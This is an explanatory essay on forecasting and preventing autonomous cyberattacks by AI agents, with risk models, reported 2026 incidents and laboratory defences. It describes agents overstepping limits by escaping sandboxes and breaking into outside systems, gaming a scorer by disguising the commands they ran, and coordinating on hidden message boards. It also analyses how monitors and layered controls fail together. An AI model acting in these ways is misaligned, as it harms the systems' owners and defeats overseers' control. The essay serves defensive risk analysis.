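Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* defends staged estimates. Yudkowsky had criticised his staged estimate of whether cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman replies that he wanted it to work, that before building the model he chose the probability at which he would sign up, and that he would have signed up if the result had been high enough. He also argues that building such a model forces people to think through the steps. Yudkowsky's two examples of failure are too few to show how often staged estimates go wrong.

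The chain rule is exact, but the estimates go wrong when a forecaster doesn't condition each stage on the earlier ones, or treats a stage as necessary when it can be bypassed. To estimate a late stage, a forecaster should imagine that all the earlier ones have happened and ask what would explain that. For example, if an agent with a blocked task has already found a way out of its sandbox, it is probably persistent, and therefore more likely to go on to attack than agents in general.

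Adding alternative routes corrects an estimate that left them out, but it can also push the estimate too high, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* explains. A forecaster who wants a high number can keep adding routes. Ten independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance that at least one works. If all ten depend on the same lapse in security, and that lapse has a 10% chance, the chance that at least one works is only 10%.

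### From one run to many

Suppose that one run in 100,000 ends in an attack. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one attack in 50,000 runs is:

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^50,000 ≈ 39%

The July attackers were far from independent. If agents attack only in groups of 700, the same average rate means attacking groups are 700 times rarer than attacking agents.

| Agents in each attacking group | Expected groups in 50,000 runs | Chance of at least one attack |
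|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 39% |
| 10 | 0.05 | 4.9% |
| 700 | 0.0007 | 0.07% |

All three rows have the same expected number of attacking agents, 0.5 per 50,000 runs. Clustering makes an attack much less likely but much larger if one occurs.

Treating related runs as independent can also make an attack seem too likely. The roughly 700 attackers in July all belonged to one episode. If they had been independent, the rate of 1.4% per run (assuming 50,000 launches) would make an attack virtually certain in another 1,000 runs.

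A forecaster can't determine which group size to use from the published cases. Anthropic's seven attacking runs fell into four cases, an average of fewer than two per case. A forecaster therefore needs to estimate separately how often episodes occur and how many agents each one involves.

### A worked estimate for one year

All the inputs in this example are invented. It estimates the probability that, within one calendar year, at least one agent run by an imaginary laboratory gains access to a real outside system that nobody asked it to touch. Incidents that nobody reports also count.

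In this example, the laboratory runs 100,000 hacking tests, in which an agent might get out of its sandbox, and 10 million ordinary tasks with permitted web access. A real list of routes would be longer and would include training runs.

The two routes have a common cause, a lapse in the laboratory's controls, such as a badly managed change to the systems that run all its agents. The forecaster puts the chance of a lapse at 20% in any given year. A lapse makes it easier for agents to get out of the test sandboxes and removes the safeguards from ordinary tasks. Each probability below assumes that the conditions in the rows above it hold.

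| Condition | Hacking tests | Ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Aim that an attack serves | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Safeguards missing or ineffective | 1 | 0.1 (1 in a lapse) |
| Reach | 0.0001 (0.01 in a lapse) | 1 |
| Opening | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Time | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| The agent attacks | 0.25 | 0.001 |

When the controls work, multiplying down the columns gives one attack in 500,000 hacking tests and one in 25 million ordinary tasks. When they lapse, attacks are 100 times as frequent in the tests and ten times as frequent in the ordinary tasks.

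To estimate the number of incidents, the forecaster multiplies each rate by the number of runs and divides by the number of attacking runs in a typical incident. The example uses ten attacking runs per incident for hacking tests, where many agents share a set-up, and two for ordinary tasks.

| | Controls work | Controls lapse |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking runs in hacking tests | 0.2 | 20 |
| Attacking runs in ordinary tasks | 0.4 | 4 |
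| Incidents in hacking tests | 0.02 | 2 |
| Incidents in ordinary tasks | 0.2 | 2 |
| Expected incidents in total | 0.22 | 4 |
| Chance of at least one | 20% | 98% |

The last row uses the formula 1 − e^(−m), where m is the expected number of incidents and e is about 2.718. It assumes that, within each scenario, incidents happen independently and at a steady rate. Weighting the two scenarios by their probabilities gives:

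0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 98% ≈ 35%

The order of these steps matters. Averaging the expected incidents first would give 0.98 a year, which the formula would convert to a 62% chance of at least one. That is too high because averaging first spreads the four incidents of a bad year evenly over the good years.

### When nothing has happened yet

A record of zero attacks doesn't mean that the probability is zero. If each of n independent trials has probability p of an attack, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still produce no attacks at least 5% of the time satisfies:

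(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0.

In AISI's tests on the live internet, five models made no unsanctioned attempts in 44 runs. The rule of three puts the upper limit on their rate at 3/44, or about 7%. That is well below the 21% for Claude Mythos 5 but above the 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so these results don't show that the five models are safer than GPT-5.6 Sol. Pooling the runs also assumes that the models behave alike. For one model with only nine runs, an exact calculation gives an upper limit of 28%.

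The n in the formula is the number of independent trials. A laboratory with 20,000 attack-free runs might claim an upper limit of 0.015% per run. If those runs came in 20 batches, and agents in a batch either attack together or not at all, n is 20 and the limit is 15% per batch.

The rule also works for periods of time. After T years without an event, the upper limit on the yearly rate is 3/T. In December 2024, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus considered whether anyone would report, before 2025, that an AI system had independently broken into another computer. No such report came, according to Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access* (2024). If a forecaster counted the two years up to then as free of such attacks, the rate could still have been as high as 1.5 a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one attack in the following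 year would be 78%.

Even that limit assumes a steady rate. *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, describes Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol as an apparent break in the trend of AI capabilities, so an uneventful record from weaker models is poor evidence about stronger ones.

### Counting the attacks of 2026

The outside estimate uses a count of past incidents instead of the preconditions. In 2026, laboratories' agents carried out at least eight break-ins that nobody had ordered. Seven are the OpenAI and Anthropic cases described earlier. In the eighth, Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems during tests by Irregular in May. According to a news report quoted by Willison, the model guessed passwords in one intrusion and found credentials in a public repository in the other two. The same report mentions a similar disclosure by Meta, which would add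 to the count if it involved a break-in.

These cases are not all independent. Irregular ran the tests behind all four Anthropic cases and the Gemini one. If its tests count as a single cause, there are four causes: Irregular's tests, the July attack, the Medicare breach and the misuse of Hugging Face accounts in May.

| What the forecaster counts | Number in 2026 | 95% interval for the yearly rate | Chance of at least one in a year, at the bottom of the interval |
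|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 8 | 3.5 to 15.8 | 97% |
| Separate causes | 4 | 1.1 to 10.2 | 66% |

The intervals assume a steady rate and treat the 2026 count as complete. Even at the lowest figure, another attack is more likely than not. At the central rate of four a year, the probability is 98%.

Pooling cases from different laboratories is reasonable only if the cases are the same kind of event. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), in *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, argues that the Anthropic and OpenAI incidents follow the same pattern, in which a model pursues its goal too far. But the forecaster still has to decide whether future tests and tasks will resemble those of 2026.

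The count is probably too low. The July attack is public only because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it (commentary in Fortune, 2026). Nobody knows what share of such attacks become public, but if half do, the true rate is twice the observed rate, and if a tenth do, it is ten times the observed rate.

People started counting because 2026 was unusually eventful, and a rate based on a year chosen for that reason tends to be too high. The laboratories have also tightened their controls since July, which could lower next year's rate, but agents are becoming more capable and more numerous, which could raise it. A forecaster can't work out the net effect from the count alone.

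### When the two estimates disagree

The forecaster has to make the estimates cover the same number of laboratories before comparing them. The worked example gives an expected 0.98 incidents a year for one laboratory, while the 2026 count covers the whole industry. The expected total for five such laboratories would be 4.9 incidents a year, close to the observed four to eight. This match is a coincidence, because the example's inputs are invented.

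If a real decomposition gave one incident every 20 years for the whole industry, the record would contradict it. Averaging the forecast with the observed rate would hide the reason they disagree. The forecaster may have missed a route. For example, someone who considered only sandbox escapes in 2025 would have left out the Medicare breach, in which the agent had permission to use the web. The forecaster may also have estimated a factor for the wrong group, such as the propensity of agents in general when the route involves agents whose tasks are blocked.

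The record can also show that one scenario deserves more weight. In the worked example, the forecaster started with a 20% chance of a lapse. Suppose the year ends with at least one attack, which had a 98% chance in a lapse and a 20% chance otherwise. Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability in the light of evidence, gives the new chance that the controls had lapsed:

(0.2 × 0.98) / (0.2 × 0.98 + 0.8 × 0.20) ≈ 55%

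If nothing changes, the chance of an attack in the following year rises from 35% to 63%. If the forecaster were certain that the laboratory had repaired the lapse, the chance would fall to 20%. Forecasters should rarely be that certain, as the escape through OpenAI's rebuilt package service showed.

The final answer should be a range because the inputs are uncertain. The table varies two of them, the original chance of a lapse and how readily agents attack.

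| Assumptions | Chance in the first year | Chance in the second year, after an attack in the first |
|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of a lapse, agents attack a third as often | 10% | 31% |
| Main example | 35% | 63% |
| 50% chance of a lapse, agents attack three times as often | 74% | 83% |

A forecaster could report 63% for the second year, with a range of 31% to 83%, and state which assumptions produce the low and high figures. The range isn't a 95% interval, because nobody has shown that the true inputs lie within the limits assumed for them 95% of the time.

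The weight the record deserves depends on how many separate episodes it contains and how much has changed since. For the whole industry, four separate causes in one year rule out a tiny probability unless the repairs have been extraordinarily effective. For one laboratory with no known incidents, a short record narrows the estimate very little, so the forecaster has to rely mostly on the decomposition.

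### How published forecasts have fared

Forecasters expected an AI system to break out of its assigned environment later than one apparently did. In July 2025, the median date among 14 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will an AI gain unauthorized access to systems* (2025) was July 2028. By November, with 16 forecasters, the median had moved later, to 20 November 2028, with only a 25% chance of the event by 8 April 2027. Claude's first known break-in came in January 2026. If it meets the question's criteria, the event happened about 15 months before that April date. Events given less than a 25% chance happen often enough that one miss doesn't discredit the forecasters, but their median had been moving further from the date of the break-in.

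Forecasts with longer deadlines gave higher probabilities. Manifold's prediction market *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access* stood at 88% with a deadline of 2033. Forecasters who agreed that such an attack was coming could still be far wrong about the date.

They have also been too early. In mid-2023, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will an agentized-LLM system like Auto-GPT be first reported* (2023) was that an agent like Auto-GPT, an early AI agent program, would first be reported to have done significant harm in May 2024. The question was still unresolved after forecasting closed. The earliest large case described here, the extortion of 17 organisations with a coding agent, dates from 2025.

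Three forecasts gave low probabilities to attacks by fixed dates, and none of the three events happened. The 2024 Metaculus question about a reported break-in stood at 5%. *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023) drew a 1% forecast for a disaster widely attributed to an AI cyberattack before 2025. *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (RAND Forecasting Initiative, 2025) ended at 4%, with 67 forecasters, for disruption of a G20 country's critical infrastructure before July 2026.

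These successes are weak evidence of skill. If the forecasts were exactly right and the events independent, there would be a 90% chance that none of the three happened, and a forecaster who gave each of them 0.1% would have looked slightly better. The RAND question also concerns attacks by states and requires AI involvement, attribution to a state and serious disruption together, so its answer doesn't support a low estimate for attacks that nobody ordered.

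These probabilities depend on the period they cover. People answered the 5% question with about three weeks left, and the same rate over a whole year would give a 57% chance. Some of the 5% may also have reflected doubt about what would count as a qualifying report. Metaculus' *Will it be confirmed before 2027* (2026) has a similar ambiguity. Its 14 forecasters gave a 7% chance that someone would confirm that the July agents had taken the files that make up an OpenAI model. That number depends both on whether the agents took the files and on whether someone confirms it in time.

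Forecasters have also misjudged how fast capability grows. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for the hacking benchmark Cybench was 20 percentage points too low. It suggests that many respondents may have neglected existing trends and expected laboratories to hold back high scores to avoid scrutiny. A forecaster who makes the same mistake will set the capability factor too low.

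For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts, superforecasters and the public about harm on a much larger scale. They estimated the probability of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave it 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. Respondents most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure.

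Experts and superforecasters also gave the event, if it happens at all, a 25% chance of coming by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. Multiplying by the experts' 62% chance that it happens gives roughly 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035. These figures cover many kinds of harm, and most of the break-ins known from 2026 did far too little damage to count, so the figures aren't forecasts of autonomous attacks.

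The survey also covered cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025. For 2031, the median expert expected $46 billion if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Many respondents named deception, such as deepfakes and personalised messages, as a main driver, so most of those losses may be unrelated to agents breaking into computers.

The survey closed on 10 June 2026, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. A national security survey that IST ran with the same institute also closed before the incidents became known. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that many respondents have since had to revise their predictions.

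### Choosing what to watch

The Forecasting Research Institute has developed a way to prepare such revisions in advance. In McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues' *Conditional Trees*, experts build simplified Bayesian networks out of questions that will have clear answers, in order to find early events that would change a forecast of something much later.

For its study, the institute asked 21 AI experts for events that bear on whether AI will reduce the human population below 5,000 by 2100. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) turned the four most informative events into public questions. For each event, forecasters estimate the probability of that population outcome twice, once assuming the event happens and once assuming it doesn't.

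The same approach would work for attacks. Suppose an outside auditor might find, by the middle of the year, that a laboratory's hacking tests have an open internet connection. With invented numbers, a forecaster gives that finding a 30% chance, and puts the chance of an attack by the end of the year at 90% if the auditor finds it and 40% if not:

0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 40% = 55%

The forecaster now has an overall estimate of 55% and has already decided how to revise it. If the two conditional estimates were 56% and 55%, the audit wouldn't be worth waiting for. Writing the revision down in advance also makes it harder to explain away bad news.

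### What an investigator had expected

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators of the July attack, later described five things she had got badly wrong beforehand. She knew that several OpenAI models had been involved, but she had assumed that a few agents had escaped separately or that one agent had started some helpers. She had thought that reports of agents "leaving notes" were either garbled accounts of ordinary summaries or references to agents sometimes finding each other's files. The investigators instead found several message boards, with more than 70,000 messages and files on the main one.

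If she had made a forecast from her original assumptions, she would have treated the escapes as nearly independent. She had also assumed that the agents wanted the answers to their tasks, so she would have listed the wrong likely targets. And she was surprised by how often agents gave up their own chances in order to help the group, which makes large attacks more likely than if each agent acted separately in its own interest.

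Finally, Cotra was surprised that in about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had made it look as if it was running one command while it ran another. The agents were trying to fool the test's automatic scorer, and the examples she saw were small, fairly obvious attempts. She saw no successful attempt to rewrite logs afterwards, but couldn't rule one out after 13 July. Outside estimates depend on such transcripts, so if agents learn to falsify them well, a search that finds no attacks will be much weaker evidence that none happened.

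Cotra's list of surprises is one person's account, written in hindsight, and it leaves out what she had expected correctly. It is useful to a forecaster because most of her errors were about how the attack worked. Wider ranges around her original numbers would not have corrected these errors, because she had not pictured a message board.

At the end of August 2026, Cotra predicted that within six months the most advanced agents would probably be able to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company and keep it running. Her forecast is about what agents will be able to do, not how likely they are to do it.

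## Which condition should a defender remove first?

A laboratory should first cut off network access in every run that doesn't need it, because an agent that can't contact an outside system can't attack one. A possible victim can't control which systems other people's agents can reach, but it can fix its own weaknesses. Detecting intruders quickly may help more, since it works however the intruder got in.

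### Cut sets and risk reduction

An autonomous cyberattack is possible under 16 combinations of safeguards, route and opening. These are its minimal cut sets, because none includes an unnecessary condition. Removing exposed credentials eliminates four of them, removing unintended routes eliminates eight, and removing reach altogether eliminates all 16.

These counts ignore how likely each set is. Risk reduction measures how far the total probability falls when a defender removes one condition. Suppose a target has a 50% chance of an exposed credential and, independently, a 50% chance of a usable software flaw. The chance of at least one opening is:

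1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%

Removing every exposed credential lowers the chance of an opening only from 75% to 50%, because the agent can still use a flaw. Fixing the flaws as well lowers it to zero. Either fix alone lowers the chance by 25 percentage points, but both together lower it by 75, so a defender who assesses fixes one at a time can undervalue doing both. Removing the agent's reach blocks every attack that needs a network route, whatever openings the target has.

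Engineers also calculate how far the overall chance would rise if one condition became certain, which shows what most needs protecting. If agents have reach in 10% of runs, the chance of both reach and an opening is 7.5%. That chance rises to 75% if reach is certain, but only to 10% if an exposed credential is certain.

### What a laboratory can change

A laboratory can change the task, the safeguards, reach and its response time. The table shows the effect of five remedies, each applied alone to the imaginary laboratory from the one-year estimate. That laboratory runs sandboxed hacking tests and ordinary tasks on the web, and its control occasionally lapses.

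| Remedy | Chance of at least one attack in a year | Expected incidents | Expected attacking runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 0.98 | 5.3 |
| No agent gets out of a test sandbox | 32% | 0.56 | 1.1 |
| Agents attack a third as often | 20% | 0.33 | 1.8 |
| Controls never lapse | 20% | 0.22 | 0.6 |
| No attacks from ordinary tasks | 19% | 0.42 | 4.2 |
| Responders stop three in four attacks that would have succeeded | 17% | 0.24 | 1.3 |

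Sealing the test sandboxes barely changes the chance of an attack, because agents on ordinary tasks can still reach the web. But it prevents about four-fifths of the attacking runs, because the hacking tests produce the larger incidents. So the best remedy depends on whether the laboratory wants to make attacks less likely or to limit their size.

The laboratory also cannot cut off the network for an agent whose job is to use it, like the one that broke into the Medicare portal. It has to rely instead on solvable tasks, clear limits, safeguards and a quick response.

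The result in the last row depends on responders doing equally well when other controls lapse. If the lapse also disables their monitoring, the chance of an attack is 24% instead of 17%, so a remedy is worth much less if it tends to fail along with the controls it backs up.

### What a possible victim can change

A company that runs a public website can remove openings and shorten the time an intruder has, but it can't remove reach without shutting out its customers.

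An attacker can use any one of several openings but always needs time to do harm. In the example with a 75% chance of an opening, monitoring that stops half of all intruders before they do harm lowers the chance of harm to 37.5%. Removing every exposed credential lowers it only to 50%, and doing both lowers it to 25%. Monitoring can also catch an intruder who uses a zero-day, which prompt patching cannot prevent.

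Barriers inside a company's network give its defenders more time. In July 2026, according to OpenAI, a GPT-5.6 Sol agent running code on one Hugging Face server tried to get wider access, and the system refused. Other agents got past a network barrier around private code because they had stolen credentials for Hugging Face's internal network. A barrier that can be passed with a stolen credential adds little protection once an intruder is collecting credentials.

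Companies also have to keep checking, because several harmless-looking changes over a few weeks can combine to create a security gap. OpenAI advises them to have their own AI agents continuously try to break their most important security rules.

### OpenAI's isolation and monitoring

OpenAI started with reach, removing the package service from the affected research environment. It also described two layers of network isolation for high-risk runs, one around the sandbox and one around the whole cluster. The aim, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), is that compromising one service should not by itself provide a path to the internet. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) went further and called for frontier models to have no live internet access during training.

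On 20 September, less than four weeks after OpenAI published its plan, a model in training got past the new isolation and reached the live internet. It used a configuration mistake in DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

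Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes monitoring in which classifiers inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which can alert staff. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. For the most serious alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

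An agent can do a lot in an hour. On 11 July, Hugging Face's internal credentials appeared on the message board 29 minutes after an agent uploaded the dataset that exposed them. OpenAI has since built a control that stops a run's output within 35 seconds of a command, so the slowest step may now be deciding to give the command.

The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out that OpenAI has not disclosed what share of its total computing it monitors. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell how many runs could still go wrong unobserved.

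It is also unclear how well the monitoring would withstand a direct attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that in July, agents inside OpenAI's systems could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. Reading those credentials is different from disabling the sensors, but if one break-in can expose both the systems and their monitors, the two layers are not independent.

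### Would the alarm have come a day earlier?

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach, based on its own test, which replayed the recorded activity with the new safeguards on. Business Today reports that in that test the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

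Those figures are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's timeline, in which agents reached a public website 76 hours before a Hugging Face server first disclosed its files. Either the replay counted a later escape, or "more than 30 hours" is a very cautious way to describe about three days. In the first case, agents could have been online for a day or more before the alarm.

A replay can also overstate how well a monitor works. OpenAI used what it learned from its investigation to make the monitors in its retrospective reviews better at catching the kinds of behaviour seen in July. If the monitor in the replay had the same improvements, OpenAI tested it on the kinds of behaviour it had been improved to catch. The recorded agents also couldn't change their behaviour in response to the new safeguards.

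Even a perfect alarm doesn't guarantee that anyone stops the attack:

P(stopped) = P(alert) × P(staff pause the run given an alert) × P(pause is early enough given both)

Invented values of 95%, 70% and 90% multiply to about 60%. On 27 June, OpenAI received an alert, but its staff let the run continue. The new rule for pausing runs may therefore matter as much as the better monitor.

The September escape is stronger evidence because the monitoring had to catch something new while it was happening. It did so in 15 minutes, whereas about 11 days passed between the agents' return to the internet and the first reported alert in July. The escape is still one event, known from the company's own account.

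Several of OpenAI's other claims also rest on retrospective tests, including its finding that its product safeguards would have flagged many of the July agents' actions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes another replay, involving a model that OpenAI had withdrawn from internal use after it misbehaved in unexpected ways. New safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions in a small set of past cases, and OpenAI says the ones they missed were of low severity.

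### Anthropic's measures

Anthropic admitted in August 2026 that its hacking tests had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. When someone left the internet connection open by mistake, there were few other defences in place.

Its new measures address several preconditions. A classifier now looks for escape attempts and unexpected internet access, blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task, and alerts a person. Because it blocks the action, it counts as a safeguard and not only as a limit on time.

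Anthropic also asked outside testers to confirm that each task is solvable, check before every evaluation that the sandbox is closed, and state the limits as instructions rather than as claims about the environment. Checking the task and rewriting the prompt should take less engineering work than sealing a sandbox. In AISI's simulation, clearer limits alone cut attacks about thirtyfold.

Anthropic has studied how a willingness to attack develops. It deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments in which models could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. The same model before that training, and several publicly available Claude models, misbehaved less. Fixing such environments could therefore reduce the number of agents that attack, wherever they are later deployed.

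But the repairs depend on people acting on warnings. During a month-long freeze in April, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its training environments for problems such as broken tasks. It later found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from its monitors as false alarms.

Most of Anthropic's evidence also comes from Anthropic itself. It ran an automated search of recent transcripts and found no agent that broke through the company's internal sandbox tooling to reach forbidden outside resources, though agents did use several misconfigurations. Anthropic said it was planning an independent review with METR.

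### Safety cases before training

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successful actions. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, a kind of structured argument historically used in safety-critical industries (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026).

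OpenAI's proposal combines better training, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists its recommendations, including checking training tasks, testing every service a model could access, and keeping records that nobody can alter. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers could each veto a training run, and a run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a serious alert in time.

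A safety case is useful here because it has to cover the controls together. For example, it could state which single failure would let an agent out and what would then stop it. But the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of models inside or outside the company. The July attack took place during an evaluation, so evaluations would need the same containment.

Several vetoes may offer less protection than expected if the managers who hold them tend to make the same mistakes. If each of three managers would approve 30% of unsafe runs and their errors were independent, all three would approve 2.7% of those runs. If they all relied on the same faulty test result, the figure could approach 30%. Managers who face the same commercial pressure may also make the same mistakes.

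There is still little independent criticism of the proposal. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi is unsure the proposal would be enough but thinks it would be a great improvement if OpenAI fully implemented it. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

A later proposal from OpenAI would have companies demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross a capability threshold. It does not specify who would enforce this. The thresholds would rest partly on how well a model predicts text, but outsiders can't verify the scores OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code.

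### Testing controls when others have failed

A backup control matters only when the control in front of it has failed, so a laboratory should test the backup under those conditions. Suppose a laboratory simulates 1,000 escape attempts. The network barrier fails to stop ten, and a monitor, tested separately on all 1,000, misses ten. Multiplying the two failure rates gives a joint failure rate of 0.01%.

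But if five attempts defeat both controls, the true rate is 0.5%, or 50 times higher. The monitor misses 1% of all attempts but 50% of those that get past the barrier. The 50% is the figure that matters, and testing each control separately does not reveal it.

If the laboratory tests the whole system in working order, only ten attempts get past the barrier, which is too few for a reliable estimate. It can instead collect more escapes that got past the barrier and run them against the monitor. It can also start a simulation in which an agent already controls an internal service and check whether the next barrier holds. OpenAI's replay of the July attack was a test of this kind, since isolation had already failed, but it covered only one episode.

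Anthropic's guidance also recommends that testers ask the model to try to escape, under close supervision and with no internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models continually try to escape its research systems. Both exercises can find gaps in a barrier. To learn whether the other controls would still work, testers also have to continue the exercise after the barrier fails.

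The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of layers. OpenAI groups its protections into four layers, so there are 11 combinations in which at least two layers have failed, including six pairs. A defender could sensibly start with pairs that share a credential store, a network service or a team, because one mistake is more likely to disable both layers.

### Scoring a near miss

Laboratories can also learn from failures that stop short of an attack. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission has run its Accident Sequence Precursor Program since 1979. For an event at a power plant, analysts take the equipment failures that occurred as given, assign everything else its usual chance of failing, and calculate how likely the event was to end in damage to the reactor core. An event counts as a precursor if this probability is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if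 it is at least one in a thousand.

The same method can be applied to OpenAI's alert of 27 June. Agents had already shown the capability to attack, their aim was to pass a hacking test, the classifiers were off, and the package service gave them a route to the internet. Those four preconditions count as met, so each has a probability of 1. These guesses cover the rest:

| What still had to happen | Low | Middle | High |
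|---|---|---|---|
| Agents go after an outside system | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| They find an opening there | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Nobody stops them in time | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Conditional probability of a break-in | 1% | 12% | 43% |

The agents knocked out the package service a week later, and the attack on Hugging Face came from new test runs. The immediate outcome of the June alert was an outage, but its score made it a serious near miss even on the lowest estimate. If OpenAI had had a rule to stop any run with at least a 1% chance of an outside break-in, all three estimates would have triggered it.

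The nuclear thresholds don't apply directly, because a break-in is usually far less harmful than damage to a reactor core. A laboratory would have to set its own thresholds, and decide on the probabilities before an alert arrives. Anyone who scores the June alert today already knows what happened in July and may set the probabilities too high.

Scores also make a year without an attack easier to interpret. If a laboratory records 20 independent near misses in a year, each with a 5% chance of becoming an attack, it should expect one attack on average but would still have a 36% chance of having none. The cases in which Claude used a misconfiguration without compromising an outside system are good candidates for scoring.
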